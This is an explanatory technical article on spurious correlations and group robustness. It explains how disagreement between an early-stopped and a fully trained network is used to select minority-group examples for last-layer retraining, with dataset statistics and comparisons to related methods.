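# Disagreement between an early-stopped and a fully trained network as a way to find minority-group examples

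## Minority groups, spurious correlations and retraining the last layer

Neural network classifiers often rely on spurious features, which are properties of the input that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the true classification. Such a classifier does badly on the minority of examples where the spurious feature predicts the wrong label. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, proposed finding these examples without labeling them by hand, by comparing the fully trained network with an earlier, partly trained copy and selecting the inputs on which the two differ most.

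The usual test case is an image dataset named Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The training set has 4,795 images:

- 3,498 landbirds on land
- 184 landbirds on water
- 56 waterbirds on land
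- 1,057 waterbirds on water

A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of these right and the other 240 wrong. This is 95% accuracy, the same figure that Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) give for background alone in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*.

Trained networks do a little better than that, but the pattern is similar. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, that averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on the worst of the four kinds of image. The average is still high because they weighted each kind by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the score, so a network could misclassify all of them and still score 98.8%.

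### Groups and standard training

In Waterbirds, the bird is the core feature, meaning it predicts the label everywhere, and the background is the spurious feature. A group is the set of examples that share a class and a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four groups. In a minority group, the spurious feature points to the wrong class. Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

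Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over the $N$ training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The loss $\ell$ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Every image has equal weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land account for 56 of the 4,795 terms.

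ERM does fit the small groups in its training data. The networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached 100% training accuracy on every Waterbirds group, and did poorly on the small groups only when tested on new images. The errors that a finished network makes on its own training set are therefore a poor guide to the minority groups, and a search for minority examples works better on held-out data that ERM did not use.

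### The four datasets

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from Waterbirds and three other datasets. The table below lists the group counts from LaBonte and colleagues, and the last column marks the groups on which ERM does worst. Where ERM did about equally badly on two groups, they counted both as worst.

| Dataset | Class | Spurious feature | Training examples | Share of training set | Validation examples | Worst group |
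|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | yes |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | yes |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | |
| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | yes |
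| CivilComments | neutral | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | |
| | neutral | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | yes |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | |
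| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | yes |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | yes |

The task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is to classify whether the person is blond. Gender is the spurious feature because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Blond men are the worst group, at 0.9% of the data. The test set has only 180 of them, so at accuracies near 50% the sampling error alone is close to four percentage points, and a gap of two or three points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

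For each pair of sentences in MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. When the second sentence contains a negation, 76% of training pairs are contradictions. The other 24% are the worst groups and make up 1.7% of the training set.

CivilComments contains online comments that a classifier must sort into toxic and neutral. The spurious feature is whether the comment mentions an identity such as a gender, race or religion, which 58% of toxic comments and 38% of neutral ones do. The worst group is toxic comments that mention an identity (6.6% of all comments), which is unusual because the identity mention agrees with the label. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines minority groups by size within each class, so its minority groups are neutral comments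 that mention an identity and toxic comments that don't. Counting worst-group examples in CivilComments therefore doesn't count minority examples. The low accuracy on the worst group probably has more to do with toxic comments being rare overall.

Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds validation and test sets equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class so that they could measure performance on the rare groups. They could do this only because they generated the images, and they warned that a validation set in practice would be as skewed as the training set. In the other three datasets, the validation data have roughly the training proportions. LaBonte and colleagues used half of each validation set as the held-out pool, which for Waterbirds is 600 images. About half of those images belong to the worst groups, compared with 5% of the training set. Because these groups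 are not rare in the pool, results on Waterbirds show little about how well a method finds rare examples.

### Class balancing

Class labels are available in any classification dataset, so a cheap first step is to make each class appear equally often. The larger class outnumbers the smaller by 3.3 to 1 on Waterbirds, 5.7 to 1 on CelebA and 7.9 to 1 on CivilComments, while MultiNLI has equal classes from the start. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways to do it:

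- Subsetting discards random examples of the larger class until the classes are the same size.
- Upsampling keeps all the data, but picks a class at random first and then an example from that class.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

None of these methods balances the groups, though they can shift the group proportions in either direction. On CelebA, subsetting keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it cuts the number of landbirds on water, which are in the larger class, from 184 to about 56. Worst-group accuracy rose on CelebA and fell on Waterbirds. In long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed with both upsampling and upweighting. The paper attributes this to overfitting on the small group within the small class, because its few examples come up repeatedly.

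In 2023 experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, upsampling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.1% to 66.3% but barely changed it on Waterbirds (72.4% to 72.6%). On CivilComments it fell from 63.8% to 60.2%, a change smaller than the spread between runs.

### The hypothesis behind last-layer retraining

A classification network has two parts. All the layers but the last form a feature extractor, which turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features. The last layer is linear and computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $W\phi(x) + b$. A fixed formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

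A network may fail on a minority group because the extractor never learned to represent the bird, or because it did but the last layer gives the bird too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued for the second explanation. As a toy version, let $c$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $s$ be $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and let the network answer "waterbird" when $\alpha c + \beta s$ is positive. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the answer follows the background, and every minority image gets the wrong label even though $c$ is correct. New values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would fix this without changing the features. They found that real networks behave similarly, in that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for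 the background alone.

Their main evidence comes from removing the background. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary Waterbirds data had 73.8% worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the birds stood on plain gray. A network trained only on gray-background birds got 95.5%. With no minority images in the ordinary training data, worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but still 94% on gray backgrounds.

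These networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and could have learned about birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained smaller networks from scratch on composite images with an easy digit on top (the spurious feature) and a harder picture below (the core feature). They then froze the features and fitted a new linear classifier to them. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the new classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the lower picture alone. Recovery failed when the digit always matched the label and the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck.

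The hypothesis has good experimental support, but it has limits. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer. They got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all the layers. Hill and colleagues write that there is still no substantial theoretical justification for why ERM learns core features.

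### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a method, deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take validation data with group labels. Keep every example of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group. This is the reweighting set.
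3. Run the reweighting set through the frozen feature extractor, discard the old last layer, and fit a new one by logistic regression. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes many of them to zero.
4. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

Because the background no longer predicts the class in the reweighting set, the new layer gains nothing by relying on it. The effect on accuracy was large:

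| Dataset | ERM, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, average | DFR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls by up to five points, which is the price of no longer exploiting a cue that usually works. (The CivilComments figures are over 16 overlapping groups, one pair for each identity, and do not compare with results on the four groups above.)

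LaBonte and colleagues use a simplified version that trains the last layer on small, group-balanced batches. It reaches 92.4% on Waterbirds, 87.0% on CelebA, 81.8% on CivilComments and 70.8% on MultiNLI. These figures are a target for methods that don't use group labels.

### What group labels cost

The weak point of DFR is step 2, which needs group labels. Sometimes these take little work to produce. For MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues just searched the second sentence for "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". CivilComments took more work. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released nearly 2 million comments with toxicity labels, but only 450,000 of them have identity labels. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), most comments were labeled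 by up to ten people, and some by more.

Group labels take more work to collect when the minority group is rare. The held-out half of CelebA's validation set has 9,934 faces, and a balanced reweighting set drawn from it contains 92 blond men. Someone has to go through thousands of faces to find them. Labels for gender, race or religion can also raise privacy and fairness concerns.

A harder problem than the cost of labeling is that a person has to know the spurious feature before labeling it. Qiu and colleagues stress that people rarely know it in real problems. For example, someone has to notice that the network uses a hospital's metal marker before they can sort chest X-rays by that marker. Researchers are therefore interested in a signal from the network itself that identifies minority examples without anyone having to specify what makes them a minority.

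LaBonte and colleagues use disagreement between the final network and an early-stopped one. Early stopping means ending a training run before the network has fully fitted its data. A checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved during a run, can therefore serve as the early-stopped network without extra training if it is saved partway through. They saved checkpoints at 10%, 20% and 50% of training and compared them with the final network to choose examples for selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), a relative of DFR that adjusts the existing last layer instead of replacing it.

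## How disagreement between an early and a final network is measured

SELF needs a pool of held-out inputs and two networks, the final network $f$ and the early-stopped network $g$. A cost function $c$ takes the two networks' outputs on an input $x$ and returns a disagreement score, which is higher the more the outputs differ. LaBonte and colleagues define the reweighting set $D$ as the $n$ inputs in the pool $X$ with the highest total cost:

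$$D = \underset{S \subseteq X,\ |S| = n}{\arg\max} \sum_{x \in S} c(f(x), g(x))$$

Because the total is a plain sum, the best set is just the $n$ inputs with the highest individual scores. The procedure is therefore short:

1. Run every held-out input through both networks.
2. Compute the disagreement score for each input.
3. Keep the $n$ inputs with the highest scores.
4. Ask a person for the class of each of those $n$ inputs.

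Labels come in only at step 4, so the pool can start out with no labels at all.

LaBonte and colleagues tried selecting $n$ = 20, 100 and 500 examples. The Waterbirds pool has 600 images, so $n$ = 500 selects all but 100 of them, or 83% of the pool. On the other three datasets, 500 examples are between 1% and 5% of the pool. The rule has no threshold, so it returns $n$ inputs even if the two networks barely differ on any of them. It also scores each input separately, so several near-copies of one image can all be selected.

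The amount of training the early network gets depends on the dataset. Training lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on Waterbirds, 20 on CelebA and 10 on the two text datasets. A checkpoint at 10% of training has therefore been trained on each Waterbirds image ten times, but on each online comment only once. LaBonte and colleagues chose the checkpoint and $n$ by worst-group accuracy on the other half of the validation set, a step that does require group labels.

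### Two distances between predictions

Softmax, the formula that turns the last layer's scores $z_k$ into probabilities, gives class $k$ the probability $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $p_k$ be the final network's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ the early network's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

It is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities, and it has no upper limit. The total variation distance is

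$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This one lies between 0 and 1. With two classes, it is simply the change in the probability of either class.

KL divergence differs from total variation distance mainly in that it depends on the ratio between the two networks' probabilities. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" rises from 0.01 in the early network to 0.20 in the final one on one image, and from 0.40 to 0.59 on another. Total variation distance is 0.19 for both. KL divergence is 0.43 for the first image and 0.07 for the second, because a twentyfold increase raises it much more than an increase of nearly half.

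LaBonte and colleagues used KL divergence in their experiments and total variation distance in their theorem, where it simplifies the proof. When they repeated the experiments with total variation distance, worst-group accuracy after finetuning changed by less than a percentage point on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but fell from 70.7% to 66.3% on MultiNLI and from 83.9% to 72.9% on CelebA. They describe the method as robust to the choice of distance, except on CelebA. The drop on CelebA is much larger than the spread between runs.

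KL divergence also depends on which network comes first, and the paper doesn't specify this. Its notation, $c(f(x), g(x))$, suggests $\mathrm{KL}(\text{final} \,\|\, \text{early})$. With this order, a class probability that rises from 0.01 in the early network to 0.20 in the final network scores 0.43, and a fall from 0.20 to 0.01 scores 0.18. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Putting the final network first therefore favors inputs where a class's probability rises from near zero. The opposite order favors inputs where it falls to near zero, which probably happens often because networks tend to become more confident as they train.

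A cruder measure is whether the predicted class changed. This works well for estimating a rate over a whole dataset. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained the same architecture twice on the same data with different randomness, and found that the share of unlabeled test inputs on which the two networks differed was a good estimate of their test error. The measure works less well for picking individual inputs, because each input scores either 0 or 1 and those that score 1 can't be ranked. It also ignores the size of the change, so a move in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a disagreement, but a move from 0.99 to 0.60 doesn't, though its KL divergence is 1.18.

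### An invented example

The table below gives made-up probabilities of "waterbird" for four Waterbirds images. The loss is the final network's cross-entropy. The entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how uncertain the final network's prediction is. Its maximum for two classes is 0.69.

| Image | Early network | Final network | KL(final‖early) | Total variation | Predicted class changes | Final loss | Final entropy |
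|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.02 | no | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Landbird on water | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.50 | yes | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Waterbird on land (A) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Waterbird on land (B) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | no | 3.91 | 0.10 |

With $n$ = 2, disagreement selects the landbird on water and waterbird A, both minority images. The early network classifies both by their background, and the final network classifies them correctly. Swapping the KL arguments gives 0.013, 0.53, 0.35 and 0, so the ranking stays the same in this example.

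Waterbird B is also a minority image, but measuring disagreement does not detect it because both networks confidently classify it as a landbird. It is the only one of the four images that the final network gets wrong. Disagreement identifies minority examples whose predictions changed during training, and these may not be the ones the final network gets wrong.

Total variation distance is the same whichever direction the probability changes. KL divergence can depend heavily on the direction when a probability is close to 0 or 1, but it depends little on it for the two selected images. If the landbird on water had gone from 0.30 to 0.80, so that the network got worse, its total variation distance would still be 0.50 and its KL divergence would be 0.53. This matters for datasets where the network relies more on the spurious feature as training continues.

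### Selection by errors

Selecting misclassified examples fits the same formula if the correct label replaces one network's prediction, as a distribution that puts probability 1 on the correct class. The KL divergence from the label to the other network's prediction is then $-\ln p_{\text{correct}}$, the cross-entropy loss, and the total variation distance is $1 - p_{\text{correct}}$. LaBonte and colleagues tested two such versions of SELF, one comparing the label with the final network and the other with the early-stopped network.

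The second version borrows its idea from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
2. Train a second network on the whole training set, with each example in the error set repeated many times.

The first network has to stop early because a fully trained one may fit every training example, which would leave the error set empty. On Waterbirds, the final worst-group accuracy was high when the first network was trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and dropped when it was trained for much less or much longer.

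The error set contains far more of the worst group than the training set does. Liu and colleagues count only the single group with the lowest accuracy as the worst group, and use the version of CivilComments with 16 overlapping groups:

| Dataset | Worst group's share of training set | Worst group's share of error set | Share of worst group that the error set captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
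| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

Dividing the second column of percentages by the first gives the enrichment, a group's share of the selected set relative to its share of the pool. For the worst group, it ranges from 2.2 on MultiNLI to 15.9 on Waterbirds, but over 80% of each error set still comes from outside that group. Some of these other examples come from groups on which ERM also performs badly, such as landbirds on water, which had an enrichment of 7.0. But blond women had an enrichment of 5.4 and waterbirds on water 2.4, even though the spurious feature predicts the right class for both. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because blond people and waterbirds are the rarer classes.

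They then altered the Waterbirds error set to see what mattered. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so these majority examples helped. Replacing every example in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. At least for this method, the mix of groups mattered much more than the particular images.

Selecting errors requires labeling the whole pool first. On CelebA that means 9,934 labels, compared with at most 500 for selecting by disagreement. Just Train Twice avoids this extra labeling by selecting from the training set, which already has labels. The group labels used for tuning also matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues tuned their method for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

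Selecting misclassified images also picks up mislabeled ones, which Waterbirds is known to contain. If an ordinary landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", a good network gives that label a probability near 0.01. The resulting loss of about 4.6 ranks the image above waterbird B in the example. Both networks classify the image as a landbird, so its disagreement score is close to zero. Disagreement therefore leaves out many mislabeled images, but for the same reason it leaves out hard minority images such as B. LaBonte and colleagues describe misclassification as selecting the most difficult or noisiest points and disagreement as selecting the most uncertain ones.

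Just Train Twice also requires the early network to be wrong about minority examples, whereas disagreement only requires the two networks to differ on them, whichever is wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the latest network's errors are a better guide than an early network's by recomputing the error set on Waterbirds from the second network as it trained. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50 epochs and 77.1% when they did so every 10. They also looked at CVaR DRO, which repeatedly finds the fraction of examples with the highest current loss and trains on those. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of these examples varied between 1% and 10% during training, compared with 19% for their fixed error set. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the high-loss examples than of the error set, but the high-loss set was so small that it included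 only 13% of them.

### "Disagreement" with a label

Some of the literature uses the word "disagreement" for what is really selection by error. Han, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability*, compare the prediction of a single network with the label. They first train a deliberately biased network with the loss $(1 - p^{\gamma})/\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\gamma$ is a constant between 0 and 1. Relative to cross-entropy, this loss gives more weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently, so the network leans further on the spurious feature. They then train a second network, starting from the weights of the biased one, and draw each training example with probability

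$$\frac{1 - p_{\text{bias}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{(x', y')} \left(1 - p_{\text{bias}}(y' \mid x')\right)}$$

The numerator, which Han and colleagues call the "disagreement probability", is the total variation distance between the biased network's prediction and the label, so computing it requires a label for every example. If the early network in the invented example were the biased one, waterbird B would be the most likely of the four to be selected, with a 37% chance. Disagreement between checkpoints gives the same image a score of zero. The good results that Han and colleagues report on six benchmarks are therefore evidence for selecting examples the biased network gets wrong, and have little bearing on comparing a network with its earlier checkpoint.

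### Uncertainty and dropout

The disagreement score is different from the final network's uncertainty, although LaBonte and colleagues describe disagreements as the most uncertain points. Entropy is computed from the final prediction alone, so it doesn't reflect how far that prediction moved from the early network's. Entropy and disagreement pick the same two images in the invented example, but they can differ in other cases. An image that both networks give a probability of 0.50 has the highest possible entropy and no disagreement. An image that goes from 0.95 to 0.05 has an entropy of only 0.20 but a KL divergence of 2.65.

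Like disagreement, selecting by the entropy of the final network's predictions needs no labels, and it needs only one checkpoint. It would have been a natural baseline, but the 2023 paper compares disagreement only with selection by error and random selection. Its experiments therefore don't show how much the early network adds beyond the final network's own uncertainty.

Dropout is another way to get a second prediction without saving a checkpoint. It sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero, usually during training to prevent overfitting. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2022) instead used it on the finished network in an earlier workshop paper, *Dropout Disagreement*. They ran the held-out data through the network with and without dropout, and built the reweighting set from the points where the two predictions differed. They call this "one-shot active learning" because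 it requests all the labels in a single round. The paper's poster reports that the method needed 48 class labels on Waterbirds, compared with 599 for the full held-out set.

The 2023 paper keeps dropout disagreement as a variant of SELF, but replaces the yes-or-no comparison with KL divergence and applies dropout only at the last layer, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. LaBonte and colleagues justify using dropout by citing an earlier result that it approximates a principled measure of uncertainty. They expect this uncertainty to be higher on worst-group data.

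The toy network from the previous section, which predicts "waterbird" when $\alpha c + \beta s$ is positive, gives a more concrete reason. For a waterbird on water, both terms are positive, so the prediction stays the same if dropout removes either one. For a waterbird on land, the score is $\alpha - \beta$. If $\beta$ is larger, the network predicts "landbird", but removing the background term changes the prediction to "waterbird". Dropout can change the prediction because the two terms have opposite signs, and the same conflict between features makes this a minority example. The effect is probably weaker in a real network, because many of the last layer's inputs carry information about the same feature and dropout rarely removes them all at once.

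Dropout measures how much the final prediction depends on particular features, while early stopping measures how the prediction changed over training. The argument for early stopping is that networks tend to learn simple patterns first, including those that fit the majority group.

### Roots in active learning

In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label, to learn more from fewer labels. LaBonte and colleagues place their method in a line of work on disagreement that goes back to *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, a 1994 paper by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner. Suppose that several classifiers all fit the labeled data, and one of them is correct. Labeling a new input rules out at least one classifier if they disagree on it and none if they all agree, so it makes sense to spend the labeling budget on inputs where they disagree.

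Later methods use a committee of classifiers that output probabilities. One measure in modAL, a Python library for active learning, averages the committee's probabilities into a consensus, computes the KL divergence of each member from that consensus, and uses the largest divergence as the input's score. The consensus is always the second argument of the KL divergence, so the order of the arguments is fixed.

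An early and a final network are an unusual committee because the early network isn't a serious alternative to the final one. SELF uses the new labels to finetune the final network's last layer, rather than to choose between the two networks. The argument about ruling out classifiers therefore doesn't apply directly, and the case for SELF depends on whether the selected points are useful for finetuning.

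In a closer forerunner, *Semi-Supervised Active Learning with Temporal Output Discrepancy*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) train a network in cycles. After each cycle, they request labels for the unlabeled inputs on which the network's output has changed most since the previous cycle. Their goal was to find inputs with a high loss, without reference to minority groups.

They support this with a bound that links change to loss. Take a network with a single output $f(x; w)$, where $w$ are the weights, and the squared loss $L = \frac{1}{2}(y - f)^2$. One gradient step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta (y - f) \nabla_w f$. To a first approximation, this changes the output by $\eta (y - f) \|\nabla_w f\|^2$, and the size of this change is $\eta \sqrt{2L}\, \|\nabla_w f\|^2$. A bigger error therefore means a bigger change. If $\|\nabla_w f\|^2$ is never more than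 a constant $C$, adding up $T$ steps limits the total change in the output, $\Delta(x)$, in terms of the average loss on $x$ over those steps, $\bar{L}(x)$:

$$|\Delta(x)| \le \eta\, C\, T \sqrt{2 \bar{L}(x)}$$

If the output on $x$ changed a lot, the loss on $x$ must have been high at some point between the two checkpoints. Huang and colleagues found in experiments that the average output change and the average loss on the unlabeled images fell together as labeling went on.

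The bound works in only one direction, since an input can have a high loss throughout training while the network's output on it hardly changes, as with waterbird B. The bound also covers the loss during training, not the loss at the end, so an input like the landbird on water can score highly even after the network has learned to classify it. The derivation follows gradient steps on $x$ itself, so it doesn't directly apply to held-out images, where the output changes only through steps on other images. If the training set has few similar images, those steps may barely change the output, and this is most likely for the rarest groups.

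## How much minority data the disagreements contain

A selected set can contain a high proportion of minority examples and still miss most of those in the pool. Suppose that $M$ of the $N$ examples in the pool belong to the worst group, and that a rule selects $n$ examples, $m$ of them from the worst group. The precision is $m/n$, the worst group's share of the selected set. The recall is $m/M$, the share of the worst group that the rule finds. In these terms, the enrichment is

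$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{m/n}{M/N} = \frac{m/M}{n/N}$$

In the second form, recall equals enrichment times the fraction of the pool selected. If a rule selects 1% of the pool with an enrichment of 5, it finds only 5% of the worst group.

Liu and colleagues' error set on CelebA was large enough to capture nearly all the blond men. Its precision and recall imply that it held about 14,000 faces, or 8.6% of the training set. Blond men were about 11 times as common in it as in the training set. SELF selects at most 500 of the 9,934 faces in its pool, so the same enrichment would give a recall of at most 55%.

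Enrichment also has a maximum of $N/M$, which a rule reaches when it selects only examples from the worst group. The maximum is 2 for the Waterbirds pool and 109 for the CelebA pool, so an enrichment of 1.3 is much closer to the maximum on Waterbirds than on CelebA.

### What the selected sets contain

The table below gives the worst group's share of the sets that LaBonte and colleagues selected, with the enrichment in parentheses. The enrichment uses exact pool shares from the group counts (0.92% on CelebA, 6.5% on CivilComments and 1.7% on MultiNLI), because rounded shares would distort the enrichment.

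| Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole pool) | 50% | 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% (1.3) | 2% (2.2) | 24% (3.7) | 4% (2.3) |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% (1.1) | 13% (14) | 13% (2.0) | 3% (1.8) |
| Errors of the final network | 45% (0.9) | 25% (27) | 51% (7.8) | 4% (2.3) |
| Errors of the early network | 45% (0.9) | 7% (7.6) | 37% (5.7) | 20% (12) |
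| Share if all groups were equal | 50% | 25% | 25% | 33% |

Early-stop disagreement contains the highest share of minority examples only on Waterbirds, where half the pool already belongs to the worst groups. It ranks last on CelebA and third on CivilComments. On MultiNLI it ties with the final network's errors, and both rank far below the early network's errors. On CelebA, dropout disagreement, which also needs no labels for selection, contains over six times the share of blond men that early-stop disagreement does.

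A higher minority share isn't always better. LaBonte and colleagues point out that on CivilComments, early-stop disagreement comes close to the 25% needed for equal groups, while the final network's errors exceed it. They rank early-stop disagreement as the best version of SELF overall, but by accuracy rather than minority share. On CelebA, this version reaches 83.9% worst-group accuracy despite the low share of blond men, partly because SELF also balances the classes during finetuning.

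The CelebA pool has about 91 blond men. If early-stop disagreement selects 100 faces, 2% is two blond men, compared with about one in a random sample. If it selects 500, 2% is ten, compared with about five. Recall is 2% in the first case and 11% in the second. A random sample of 100 would contain two or more blond men 23% of the time, so finding two in a single run would be weak evidence of enrichment. A random sample of 500 would contain ten or more only about 2% of the time.

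Several things limit how precisely anyone can compare these shares:

- Each share is a mean over three runs, rounded to a whole percentage and given without a spread. The 2% on CelebA could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, which puts the enrichment between 1.6 and 2.7.
- Each share is for the value of $n$ that worked best for that method, so the sets can differ in size. The final network's errors can't have used $n$ = 500 on CelebA, because 25% of 500 is 125 and the pool doesn't have that many blond men. Early-stop disagreement can't have used it on Waterbirds either, because 67% of 500 is 335 and the pool has only about 300 worst-group images.
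- Versions of the paper differ. One tried three values of $n$, and another tried six between 10 and 500. Some accuracies also differ between versions. With total variation distance on CelebA, for example, worst-group accuracy is 72.9% in one and 81.6% in another. The shares and the accuracies may therefore come from different runs.

### Rare groups and rare classes

On CelebA and CivilComments, the worst group belongs to the smaller class. A rule that favored blond people or toxic comments would therefore increase the worst group's share of the selected examples without using the spurious feature.

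This could explain the whole effect of early-stop disagreement on both datasets. Blond people make up 15% of the CelebA pool, and 6% of them are men. If a third of the selected faces were blond and the rule selected blond men and women at the same rate, 2% of the set would be blond men. On CivilComments, 58% of toxic comments mention an identity, so if 41% of the selected comments were toxic, 24% of the set would be toxic comments that mention an identity. Determining whether this happened would require the class mix of the selected sets.

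Waterbirds and MultiNLI provide better evidence that early-stop disagreement favors minority examples beyond any preference for a class. In the Waterbirds pool, half of each class has the mismatched background, so a preference for either class would leave the minority share at 50%. In MultiNLI, even a set made up entirely of "neither", the class with the most worst-group examples, would reach a share of only 2.9%. The share among early-stop disagreements exceeds both figures, though the effect is modest on both datasets.

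Based on the same group counts, drawing equally from the two classes (class balancing) would give a set with 3.0% blond men on CelebA and 29% toxic comments with an identity mention on CivilComments. Both are higher than the worst group's share under early-stop disagreement. But class balancing requires class labels for the whole pool, so the advantage of early-stop disagreement on these two datasets is that it needs far fewer labels.

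### Earlier evidence from compressed networks

LaBonte and colleagues describe their experiments in the abstract of their conference paper as "the first evidence that model disagreement upsamples worst-group data". In the body of the paper, they add the qualifier "to the best of our knowledge". They had already reported something similar on their 2022 workshop poster, where they wrote that a network and its "resource-constrained" version disagree disproportionately on the minority group, and they plotted dropout disagreements on Waterbirds and CelebA.

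Research on compressed networks had found a related pattern by 2020. Pruning is a way to make a network smaller by setting many of its weights to zero, usually those closest to zero already. It often barely affects average accuracy. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for the images on which it does make a difference:

1. Train 30 networks without pruning and 30 with a given fraction of their weights pruned during training.
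2. For each image, find the class that most of the unpruned networks predict and the class that most of the pruned ones predict.
3. Select the image if the two classes differ.

The procedure uses no labels. It also averages out much of the randomness between training runs, which a comparison of two networks can't do, but it requires training 60 networks.

They then asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images, half of them selected this way, without revealing which were which. Three properties were much more common among the selected images:

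| Property | Selected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong, or image insufficient to determine it | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects in the image | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Requires telling apart very similar classes | 43.6% | 8.9% |

Corrupted images, such as blurred ones, were about equally common in both sets. The first row suggests that many images with bad labels are ambiguous enough to cause disagreement, so SELF may include them when it selects by disagreement.

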